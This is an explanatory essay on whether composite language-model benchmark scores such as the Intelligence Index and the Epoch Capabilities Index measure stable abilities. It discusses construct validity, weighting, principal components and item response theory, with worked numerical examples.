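# Do composite benchmark scores measure stable abilities in language models?

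## What composite benchmark scores are and what they are used to claim

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with rules for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. A composite benchmark score combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one number. Two well-known composites for language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) are the Intelligence Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. People tend to treat such a number as a measure of the model's capability, roughly as they might treat an IQ score. They may be right, but that reading needs an argument with several parts, and any part could be wrong even if the others are right.

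A release from November 2026 shows how a model's gains can differ between composite scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points on the index over its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and moved into second place. It gained nothing on the firm's Coding Agent Index, a separate composite for programming work. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the Intelligence Index and lost 3 on the coding one. The two indices contain different tasks, so these results are not necessarily inconsistent. But most readers would take the Intelligence Index gain to mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable than its predecessor, and that claim needs a definition of "more capable" beyond a higher score on this index.

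### From single answers to a claim about ability

People combine a model's answers to individual questions into a benchmark score, then combine several benchmark scores into a composite. They use the composite to infer an ability, and use that ability to predict how the model will behave on work outside the tests.

A composite benchmark score is built from items, each of which is a question or task with a rule for scoring the answer. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives the example of continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, where the answer 21 gets an error of 0 and any other answer gets an error of 1. The benchmark score is the average over all items. The scoring rule can change the score considerably. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows, Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 68.5% when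 partly finished workflows earn partial credit. The same answers score 41.6% when the model earns credit only for workflows where it met every objective and broke no rule.

Test makers draw items from an item pool, a collection of questions that can supply one or more benchmarks. CritPt v2, for instance, has 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in announcing version 5 of its index that it leaves out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts and scores models on the other 40. When two benchmarks draw on the same pool, they can share questions, which can make their results agree for a reason unrelated to ability.

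Next comes the composite. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks:

| Category | Benchmark | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks from long office projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 business workflows | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks on long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to real software | 15% |
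| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 command-line tasks | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 research workflows | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 physics questions | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 factual questions | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

Accuracy on the 3,000 factual questions carries 10% of the index (another 5% for that benchmark rewards not guessing), and the 40 physics questions also carry 10%, so one physics question counts as much as 75 factual ones. A 5-point gain in the index could come from gaining 5 points on everything, or from gaining 20 points in one category and none in the other three. When version 5 appeared, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest total but led only three of the nine benchmarks, and five other models led the remaining six. ECI avoids hand-set weights by fitting a statistical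 model to the scores, though this raises other questions.

Inferring an ability from a composite score is a bigger step, because nobody can observe an ability directly. Social scientists use the word "construct" for the property a test is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, contrasts constructs with a person's height, which can be measured directly. The statistical counterpart of a construct is a latent ability, an unobserved quantity that is supposed to explain a pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, a language model's score on each benchmark equals its ability times a weight for that benchmark, plus error. Fitting this equation to a table of scores gives an ability estimate for every model in the table. The fit alone cannot establish whether that estimate corresponds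 to anything one would call mathematical reasoning.

Publishers of composite scores present them as measures of general ability, with varying caution. Epoch AI compares ECI to an IQ test and describes its target as a "broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". Artificial Analysis calls its index a "helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence", but says it may not apply directly to every use.

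Users, though, want to predict how a model will do on their own work. Kearns points out that people care little about any particular maths benchmark. They care whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. Freiesleben argues that readers interpret a term like "reasoning" as they would for a person, and so expect related strengths, such as broad knowledge or a good memory, that the test didn't measure. Psychologists have studied which of these abilities go together in people, but the expectation needs fresh evidence for language models, and it can mislead. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the version of ECI restricted to software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Someone who chose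 a programming model by its general ECI would therefore have picked the one that scored lower on the software engineering benchmarks.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely a score would repeat if the model were tested again under comparable conditions. If a model gets 72% on CritPt today and 55% tomorrow, with nothing changed, the score is unreliable. Repeating the questions improves reliability, which is why Artificial Analysis runs each of the 40 physics questions five times. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports the claim that a score measures what it is said to measure, such as skill in physics for CritPt.

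Part of that evidence comes from comparing tests. Convergent validity means that tests of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different constructs agree less. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A model that scores above average on one should also score above average on the other. But if MATH scores correlated as strongly with geography trivia scores as with FrontierMath scores, they would be evidence only of some general ability to do well on benchmarks, not of a specifically mathematical ability.

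One well-known threat is contamination, which occurs when a model is exposed during training to benchmark items, their answers or close copies. A model that has memorised the published solutions to a maths exam can score highly on it without working anything out. Partly for this reason, benchmarks with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

Even without contamination, a score can be perfectly reliable and still invalid. Suppose a history test has 100 multiple-choice items with four options each, and the correct option is the longest in 90 of them. A program that always picks the longest option will score 90 every time, though it contains no knowledge of history. If the options were all the same length, it would score about 25, as expected from guessing. If tests of law, medicine and geography had the same flaw as the original history test,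 the program would score 90 on each, and its average across the four tests would also be 90. Averaging removes errors that differ from test to test, but not an error that all the tests share. Psychology has also struggled with the confusion between reliability and validity. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* argues that even replicable results are uninformative when the measures behind them lack validity.

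### What "stable ability" could mean

The phrase covers at least three claims. The first is that the same model, run on the same items a week later, will get about the same score. The second is that the ranking of models holds when the questions change, so that the model ahead on one set of maths problems would also be ahead on a fresh set. The third, which is the one most users care about, is that the ability predicts results on new tasks, including work that looks nothing like the tests. Each claim needs its own evidence, since the longest-option program satisfies the first but not the other two.

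In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the software that grades some of the answers in its Intelligence Index. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This suggests that scores are fairly repeatable on the same questions, but it doesn't show how they would change with different ones.

Artificial Analysis changed the questions in its composite benchmark twice within about a week in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 first on version 4.2, with GPT-6 Astra second and 4 points ahead of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.3 replaced one benchmark and upgraded another to a harder edition. Artificial Analysis reports that Fable 5.1 and Astra tied at 53 on this version, and that Astra led Sol by 6 points. Astra had scored 61 under version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra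 (max)* page. The lower score is harmless, since the tests got harder for every model. The changes in the gaps between models are more interesting, and they became large with version 5 in October, when the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or is about to) went from 3 points to 12.

That jump has at least two possible explanations. Open-weight models may have done well on the older tests because their developers trained them towards those tests, which the private questions then exposed. Or the new tests may include more of the tasks these models are bad at. The gap is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private, and this is some evidence that the first explanation is incomplete. We can't tell from the totals alone which explanation is right. Either way, anyone who concluded in September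 that open models had nearly caught up was relying on a particular choice of questions.

### Where the idea comes from

The statistical idea behind a single number for ability is more than a century old. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He inferred that a general ability, now called *g*, is common to all the tests. Psychologists still debate what *g* is and whether it is anything more than a summary of the correlations between test scores. Language models' benchmark scores correlate in a similar way, and researchers disagree about why.

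The question of what justifies saying that a test measures a given property took its modern form half a century later. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked on what testers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed one of the concepts that came out of this work. Some tests are fairly simple to validate. The tester gives the test, obtains an independent measure of what it is meant to predict, and computes the correlation between the two, as when an employer compares aptitude test scores with later job performance. Cronbach and Meehl call these cases criterion-oriented. A test of reasoning can't be validated this way because no single outcome is equivalent to reasoning.

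Their solution was a "nomological network", a set of expected relations between the construct, other constructs and observations. In Freiesleben's account, researchers start with a theory. They might predict, for example, that reasoning correlates to some degree with working memory and affects performance on syllogisms and number sequences. They then check whether the measurements correlate as predicted. If the measurements don't, either the test or the theory needs revision. Freiesleben thinks that developers of language model benchmarks have largely skipped the step of forming a theory.

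Composite indices for AI spread for a more practical reason, because single benchmarks saturate. Once the leading models all score near the maximum, a test no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, from its Intelligence Index in September 2026 for this reason. Epoch AI built ECI, which draws on 41 benchmarks, to compare models over longer periods than any single test remains useful. A fixed weighted average can saturate too. When version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index came out in January 2026, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, an article on the news site The Decoder, reported a top score of 50, down from 73 on the previous version. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 61 and Artificial Analysis was replacing tests again.

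### Who relies on composites

Buyers use composite scores, usually alongside price, to choose a model. GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both score 57 on the Intelligence Index, but Sol costs about 15% as much per task. A company can save a lot of money by using Sol instead of Astra, provided that the score reflects the abilities its work requires. For buyers with narrower needs, Artificial Analysis also publishes composites for fields such as law, healthcare and finance.

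Researchers who study trends need a scale that keeps its meaning for years, which is harder to achieve than a ranking of current models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind ECI, proposes using such a scale to detect sudden accelerations in progress, such as those that might follow if AI systems took over AI research. Globaia, an environmental and risk site, had charted the AI race with the Intelligence Index since 2023, but version 5 re-scored only the newest models, so the site switched to ECI in November 2026. Epoch AI's ECI has a milder form of the same problem, because adding new data can shift old models' scores by a few points.

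Developers and regulators have started to use benchmark evidence to judge risk. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind ECI, and members of its AGI safety team helped write it. Anthropic has used a composite in a risk assessment. Kearns cites Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", as assessed with technical tools that include benchmarks. Misreading a composite is more serious in these uses than in choosing a product, because a buyer can switch to another model, while a developer who relies on a composite to notice that a model has become dangerous may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

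## Stating what the score is meant to measure

A buyer choosing a programming model and a regulator looking for dangerous models may consult the same composite score but need it to support different conclusions. So validation starts with a written claim about what the score shows. The claim "this score measures reasoning" is too vague to check, because almost any result would be compatible with it. It doesn't specify whether reciting a memorised proof counts as reasoning, which models it covers, or what anyone may conclude from a high score.

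A claim about an imaginary maths benchmark might read: "Among general-purpose language models released in 2026 and run without a calculator, accuracy on these 500 questions ranks models by their ability to solve unfamiliar school-level word problems, well enough to choose one for checking homework." This specifies the construct, the tasks, the population of models and the intended use, and it could be wrong about any of them. If scores fall sharply when the names and numbers in the questions change, the models were probably not solving unfamiliar problems. If the top-ranked model checks homework no better than the tenth, the score is not useful for that purpose, even if it measures problem-solving.

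The population being tested is the easiest part of this statement to forget. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that psychologists choose and score test items according to how a sample of some population answered them. The SAT, an American college admission exam, would not be a suitable test for small children. Language models differ even more than children do from the people who took these tests, and evidence about one generation of models may not apply to the next.

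If a benchmark's makers state only loosely what it measures, other people may later claim that it measures something broader. The makers of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, wanted to measure knowledge that models acquire in training. Sühr and colleagues found that the paper on its successor, MMLU-Pro, described MMLU and two other benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence", a claim that none of the three benchmarks' makers had made.

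Benchmark developers can also make a weaker claim about what their scores measure. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) presents its scores as reflecting observed performance, not underlying competence. That claim is easier to defend, though the questions must still represent school science fairly. The drawback is that most users want to know about competence.

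### Three accounts of validity

Testing theorists disagree about what it takes to support a claim about an ability. Freiesleben compares three accounts, and a "mathematical reasoning" score would need different evidence under each.

One way to state what a score is meant to measure is to describe the ability's nomological network, Cronbach and Meehl's term for the relations that connect it to other properties. These relations can be statistical, but some must involve observations. Freiesleben wants researchers to write the network down before they build any benchmark, and then to build a separate benchmark for each task that makes up the ability.

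He suggests borrowing the starting network from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of how human cognitive abilities fit together. Such a network might predict that reasoning is linked to working memory but has no correlation with emotional intelligence. For mathematical reasoning, it could also predict a strong correlation with independently written maths tests. The network also has to be public. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the other that it doesn't.

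The psychometricians Samuel Messick and Michael Kane treated validity as a property of the inferences people draw from a score. Suppose a school wants to use the mathematical reasoning score to choose an AI tutor. Justifying that use would require evidence that the model's answers predict its results on similar problems, that those results reflect reasoning, and that a model that reasons well will tutor well. If a model solved every problem but explained none of them well, the score could be valid for ranking problem-solvers but not for choosing tutors. Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using a score as part of its validity.

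According to the causal account in *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. For a benchmark to measure mathematical reasoning, then, mathematical reasoning would have to exist in language models, and models with more of it would have to score higher because of it. The score of the program that always picks the longest option doesn't meet this condition, because something other than mathematical reasoning causes it. For real models, evidence might come from studying their internal workings. Researchers have found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition, but Freiesleben thinks the results are too fragmentary to support claims about anything as broad as reasoning.

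That is his main reason for rejecting the causal account. He also thinks it would be too strict to stop talking about capabilities until the evidence arrives, because such talk helps people describe and predict what models do. He objects that Messick and Kane offer plenty of guidance on justifying conclusions but little on what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. Building one is also more practical for language models than for people, because running another benchmark on the same model is easy, whereas psychologists struggle to test the same people on dozens of constructs.

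Borsboom objects to Freiesleben's use of a network of predicted correlations, because correlations of any size are never enough to show that a test measures an ability. In language models, bigger models tend to do better at nearly everything, and Kearns argues that ability estimates can end up standing in for model size. A network that predicts positive correlations among maths tests would then be confirmed by differences in size rather than in mathematical ability. Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure exists, correlations should follow from it, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. This seems right, but it leaves open that a model could satisfy the whole network without having the ability. The network therefore relies heavily on negative predictions, such as a weak correlation between maths scores and geography trivia, to distinguish the ability from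 model size.

A second problem is that the starting network describes people. Sühr and colleagues insist on checking for measurement invariance first. In the usual statistical model, the score on item *i* is

X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>

where ξ is the ability, α<sub>i</sub> is the item's baseline, λ<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the item depends on the ability, and ε<sub>i</sub> is noise. Invariance means that a person and a language model with the same ξ have the same chances of every possible set of answers. If α or λ differs between people and models, equal totals don't indicate equal ability. Freiesleben knows that the human theory may not transfer. He treats it as a first draft, which has the advantage of keeping the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to what users will take the word to mean. But he also advises researchers to suspect the benchmark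 first when data and theory conflict. Unless they say in advance which results would count against the theory, they can go on blaming benchmarks indefinitely.

Psychologists have also struggled to state what their tests measure. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that their field worked with "crude, half-explicit formulations". They added that a construct's meaning stays loose when its nomological network, the set of laws linking it to other constructs and to observations, is sparse. Schimmack finds that few psychologists have followed their advice to test measures with these networks, even though the term "construct validity" is popular.

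It probably makes sense to combine two of these accounts for composites. Messick and Kane's approach suits a score that people use for such different purposes, and we need at least a small network to give the word "ability" some meaning.

### What benchmark makers do in practice

Claims as explicit as the one about word problems seem to be uncommon. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and screening by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, narrowed 46,114 papers to 522, and 29 expert reviewers discarded another 77. The reviewers then recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, how it did so, and what its makers claimed.

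About 22% of the papers never defined the thing they set out to measure. Among the definitions that did exist, roughly half were contested: the main text gives 47.8%, while the counts in the appendix imply nearly 53%. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. Some 42.6% took at least part of their questions from existing benchmarks, which is a good reason to look for shared questions before combining scores. (A later passage puts reuse of benchmarks and human exams together at 38.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the higher figure.)

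The figure for missing definitions is less reliable than it appears. Pairs of reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers and agreed on whether a paper defined its target only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Deciding what counts as a definition may itself be difficult. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which composites use too. The reviewers found a mismatch between a paper's claims and the scope of its own definition in only 18 cases. On this evidence, benchmark makers rarely claim more than their definitions cover, and the problem is with the definitions themselves.

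Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K fares | What they would add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Its makers describe both the problems and the "informal reasoning" they probe | Separate the effects of reading comprehension and logical reasoning |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Arithmetic slips can lower scores, so the makers gave their model a calculator | Let models answer with an expression that the grader evaluates |
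| Use a representative dataset | Writers worked from varied prompts, and people checked the questions | Reworded versions of the questions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The questions are new | Nothing |
| Prepare for contamination | Models do significantly worse on similar new questions | Held-back questions, and a marker string for detecting the test in training data |
| Compare models statistically | Large sample, with repeated runs and standard deviations | Nothing |
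| Analyse the errors | The makers did no error analysis | A classification of mistakes |
| Justify construct validity | The makers explain how it improves on older maths sets | A discussion of how maths problems relate to logical reasoning |

They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but that inferring "logical reasoning" from that performance needs more explanation. They also advise measuring the parts of a broad ability separately. Similarly, *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) recommends publishing retrieval and reasoning indices alongside a total.

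### An effect of ability, or a summary chosen by its makers

Anyone who publishes a composite should also decide whether its component scores are meant to be effects of an ability or just ingredients of an index. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates the difference with two examples from social science. Dominant people tend to agree with statements like "I would make a good military leader" because they are dominant. This is a reflective model, in which the trait causes the answers. Socioeconomic status fits a formative model, in which researchers construct the variable from measures such as income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases someone's status, but the increase in status doesn't cause the pay rise.

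For benchmark scores x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, the two readings look like this:

- **Effect of an ability:** x<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>θ + ε<sub>i</sub>, with θ for the ability and the other symbols as before.
- **Weighted index:** C = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>, where the makers choose the weights w.

The two interpretations of a composite score differ in what happens when one benchmark is removed. If all the benchmarks are effects of the same ability, the estimate gets noisier but still refers to that ability. If the composite is an index, removing a benchmark changes what the score means. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, makes the same point about changing the weights.

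Someone who claims to measure an ability has to show that it explains the pattern of scores. The benchmarks should correlate, and among language models of equal ability, results on one benchmark should not help predict results on another (this is called local independence). Even then, a good statistical fit doesn't prove the claim. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins and the experimenter treated the outcomes as answers to test items. The data perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard model in item response theory (IRT), a family of models that predict the chance of a correct answer from the test taker's ability and the item's properties. Yet nobody would conclude from this fit that the participants differed in their ability to toss heads.

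The same paper argues that an estimate can be wrong only if there is a true value it differs from. So a researcher who reports an "underlying capability" with error bars, as users of ECI might, seems committed to the capability's existence, which Freiesleben's account was supposed to avoid. The researcher could respond that the estimate is only a device for predicting other scores, but then it should be judged by how well it predicts them, and Borsboom and colleagues would still ask why the predictions succeed.

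An index can be defended without showing that a single hidden quantity causes its components. The Human Development Index, for example, combines income per head, education and life expectancy, and nobody has to show that something called "development" causes all three. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli describe both the choice of these dimensions and their equal weights as normative. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) states that weights are value judgements whichever method produces them, and that an index is justified by its fitness for a purpose and its acceptance by peers. Low correlations between the components needn't be a flaw, since the makers may have deliberately chosen components that differ.

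The makers of a composite score do have to defend its trade-offs. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, FrontierCode 2.0 has three times the weight of GDP.pdf, so a model can make up for losing three points on long documents by gaining one on software changes. Whether that is the right exchange rate depends on who is using the score. A simple average also makes trade-offs. As Sühr and colleagues note, MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so averaging over questions gives law almost six times the influence of chemistry.

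Researchers dispute whether an index counts as measurement. *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* (2018) reports that most authors now reject formative measurement, with a few exceptions. The dispute matters less to a buyer, who can use a sensible index either way, than to someone who wants to say that a model has become more intelligent. The Intelligence Index has hand-set weights, which make it an index even though its name suggests a measure of intelligence. A good defence of the weights would support using the number to compare products, but it would not show that a single ability lies behind the nine benchmarks.

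### A validity argument for three benchmarks

Suppose a firm averages a model's accuracy on one maths, one coding and one science benchmark and publishes the result as a "technical score". The firm could make two testable claims about general-purpose language models released in 2026 and tested with the same tools and budget. The first is that the score ranks these models by a general ability to solve technical problems with checkable answers. The second is that a company can use the score to shortlist models for engineering work.

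The argument runs as follows. The questions represent the three fields, and models answer them by solving them. Scores in the three fields rise and fall together because they depend on a common ability, and the average tracks that ability. Engineering work draws on the same ability, so models with higher averages should do better at it. Each step rests on assumptions that someone could test:

| Assumption | Result that would count against it |
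|---|---|
| Equal weights suit the intended users | Other defensible weights put different models on the shortlist |
| The benchmarks don't share questions | Correlations between them drop sharply once the firm removes shared items |
| Models and questions supply independent evidence | The correlations disappear when each family of related models counts once |
| Models solve the questions instead of recalling them | Scores fall on new questions of equal difficulty |
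| One ability explains most of the agreement | Separate maths, coding and science abilities predict unseen results clearly better |
| That ability is technical problem-solving | The score correlates just as well with trivia, or tells us nothing beyond model size |
| The ranking doesn't depend on these particular questions | Fresh questions from the same fields reorder the models |
| The score predicts engineering work | It does no better than the coding score alone |

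The weights are worth checking even in such a small composite. Suppose model A scores 90 in maths and 60 in each of the other two benchmarks, while model B scores 60 in maths and 75 in each of the others. With equal weights, both average 70. If the firm gives maths 20% and the other benchmarks 40% each, B leads by 72 to 66. An engineering company might well prefer those weights, and the firm should be able to explain why it didn't use them.

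The firm should also decide in advance how large a drop or how much reordering would change its mind, since scores will move a few points by chance. If maths, coding and science turn out to be separate abilities, the firm has to stop claiming to measure a general technical ability, but it could still publish the average as an index for companies that need all three. If the questions have leaked into training data, even the index is hard to defend, because an average of memorised answers is a poor guide to engineering work.

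## Combining many benchmarks into one number

The imaginary firm's technical score was a plain average, which is the simplest way to combine benchmarks. Three other common methods are averaging rescaled scores, taking the first principal component, and fitting an item response theory (IRT) model. All four start from a table with a row for each language model and a column for each benchmark, and turn each row into one number. They differ in how much weight they give each benchmark, how they handle missing scores, and what they assume about ability.

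### Averages, with and without rescaling

A plain average of *n* benchmarks gives each one a weight of 1/*n*. But a benchmark's influence on the ranking also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. Suppose scores on a reading test run from 88 to 92, and scores on a coding test from 20 to 80. Model X gets 92 and 40, for an average of 66. Model Y gets 88 and 50, for an average of 69. Y ranks higher even though X has the best reading score and Y has the worst, because coding scores span 60 points and reading scores span only 4.

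The firm could instead rescale each benchmark before averaging, so that the lowest score in the table becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. X now wins easily, with an average of 0.67 (1 for reading and 0.33 for coding) to Y's 0.25 (0 and 0.5). This is only an improvement if four points of reading are worth sixty points of coding. The result also depends on which other models are in the table. If the firm adds a weak model that scores 48 on reading, Y's rescaled reading score rises from 0 to 0.91, and Y overtakes X, 0.70 to 0.67, though neither model has changed. Dividing by the standard deviation, as statisticians often do, has the same problem.

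Fixed reference points avoid it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses them for WeirdML, a set of machine-learning coding tasks, where some questions have a score that guessing would achieve and a maximum below 100%:

rescaled score = (raw score − guessing score) / (maximum score − guessing score)

Rescaling sets the score expected from random guessing to 0 and the maximum score to 100%. Any score that would fall below 0 becomes 0. On a test with four options per question and a maximum of 100%, a raw score of 25% becomes 0 and 62.5% becomes 50%.

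The Intelligence Index gives each of its four categories a hand-set weight of 25% and also rescales some scores with a fixed formula. One of its benchmarks, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating, a chess-style score calculated from comparisons between models' work. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from this rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 percentage points to the AA-Briefcase score and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points to the index. If the firm had divided by 1,000, the same gain would have added 1.5 points, so the effect of AA-Briefcase on the index depends on the choice of divisor as well as the published weight.

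Averages work poorly when results are missing. If each model's average covers only the tests it took, missing results on hard tests can raise its score. If the average covers only the tests that every model took, few tests may be left. Artificial Analysis largely avoids the problem by running the tests itself under standard conditions. This is practical for nine benchmarks and current models, but much less so for dozens of benchmarks over several years.

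As indices, both kinds of average need no single ability behind them, only an exchange rate between benchmarks that the user accepts.

### The first principal component

Principal component analysis calculates the weights from the table itself. The analyst first standardises each benchmark, so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these scores that has the largest variance across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the variance.

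The first principal component gives the largest weights to benchmarks that correlate strongly with the others. Suppose two maths tests correlate with each other at 0.9 and with a writing test at 0.3. Each maths test then gets a weight of 0.66 and the writing test gets 0.37, or 39% and 22% of the total. A plain average of standardised scores would give each test a third. Writing gets less weight because the table contains two maths tests and only one writing test, not because anyone judged it less important. Adding a second writing test would change the weights.

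The standard calculation needs a score for every model on every benchmark, so the analyst has to drop models and benchmarks or fill the gaps with estimates. Dropping them can discard a lot of data. When Epoch AI calculated correlations between benchmarks, which doesn't require a full table, it still kept only a subset of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common.

The component can summarize a table of scores without any assumption about ability, but interpreting it as an ability requires the reflective model's claim that an ability causes the scores. The method also assumes that scores can keep rising linearly, though no language model can score above 100%.

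### Item response theory

IRT deals with both the limits on scores and the gaps in the table, at the price of stronger assumptions. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. If a model's ability equals the item's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Far above that level the chance approaches 100%, and far below it approaches 0, which produces an S-shaped curve.

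A computer estimates θ, a and b by searching for the values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Once it has the item values, and if all models took the same items, a model's estimated ability depends on the sum of the discriminations of the items it got right. An item with a discrimination of 2 therefore counts twice as much as one with a discrimination of 1. Items that a model never attempted do not enter the calculation.

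This version needs the answers to individual questions, which are often unavailable. Epoch AI had them for several maths benchmarks and used this formula to build a maths index. ECI covers a wider range by applying the same curve to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>))

Here the score is model *m*'s expected result on benchmark *b*, as a fraction between 0 and 1. C<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, D<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty and α<sub>b</sub> is its slope. σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same S-curve as before. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the slope reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep. One drawback of working with whole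 benchmarks is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

Take two benchmarks that both have a slope of 2, an easy one with difficulty 0 and a hard one with difficulty 2:

| Model's capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ(2 × (1 − 0)) = σ(2) ≈ 0.88 | σ(2 × (1 − 2)) = σ(−2) ≈ 0.12 |
| 2 | σ(2 × (2 − 0)) = σ(4) ≈ 0.98 | σ(2 × (2 − 2)) = σ(0) = 0.50 |

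Now suppose that model A took only the easy benchmark and scored 0.88, while model B took only the hard one and scored 0.50. Averaging whatever results are available would put A far ahead. To place them on the common scale, we run the formula backwards:

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

where ln is the natural logarithm. For A, this gives 0 + ln(0.88 / 0.12) / 2, or about 1. For B, it gives 2 + ln(0.50 / 0.50) / 2, which is 2. So B is the more capable model, and we can also predict that A would score about 0.12 on the hard benchmark. Someone could check that prediction by running the test.

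A single result is much less informative near the top or bottom of the range. On the easy benchmark, a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the estimated capability by 0.02, while a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 increases it by 0.35. On a 100-question test, one lucky answer could cause the larger increase.

This method makes much stronger assumptions than an average does. It assumes that each model has a single capability and that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, which can only be shifted or stretched. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* concedes that a single number can't fully capture what models can do, but defends the single-capability assumption as a simple starting point that produces plausible rankings.

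### Linking benchmarks through common models

The example assumed the two difficulties were known. In practice, they have to be estimated from the results of models evaluated on both tests, a step called linking. IRT was developed for educational testing, where it is used to compare students who took different exams.

Suppose model L took both benchmarks and scored 0.88 on the easy one and 0.12 on the hard one. With slopes of 2, L must be 1 unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 2 units apart. If no model had taken both, we could move the hard benchmark and every model that took it up or down the scale together without changing the predicted scores, so we couldn't tell from the data whether A or B was better.

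The slopes of real benchmarks aren't known either. With two benchmarks, if the easy one's slope and difficulty are fixed as the reference, we need at least two models tested on both to estimate the slope and difficulty of the other. With only two models, the fit is perfect whatever their scores, so we need a third to check the result.

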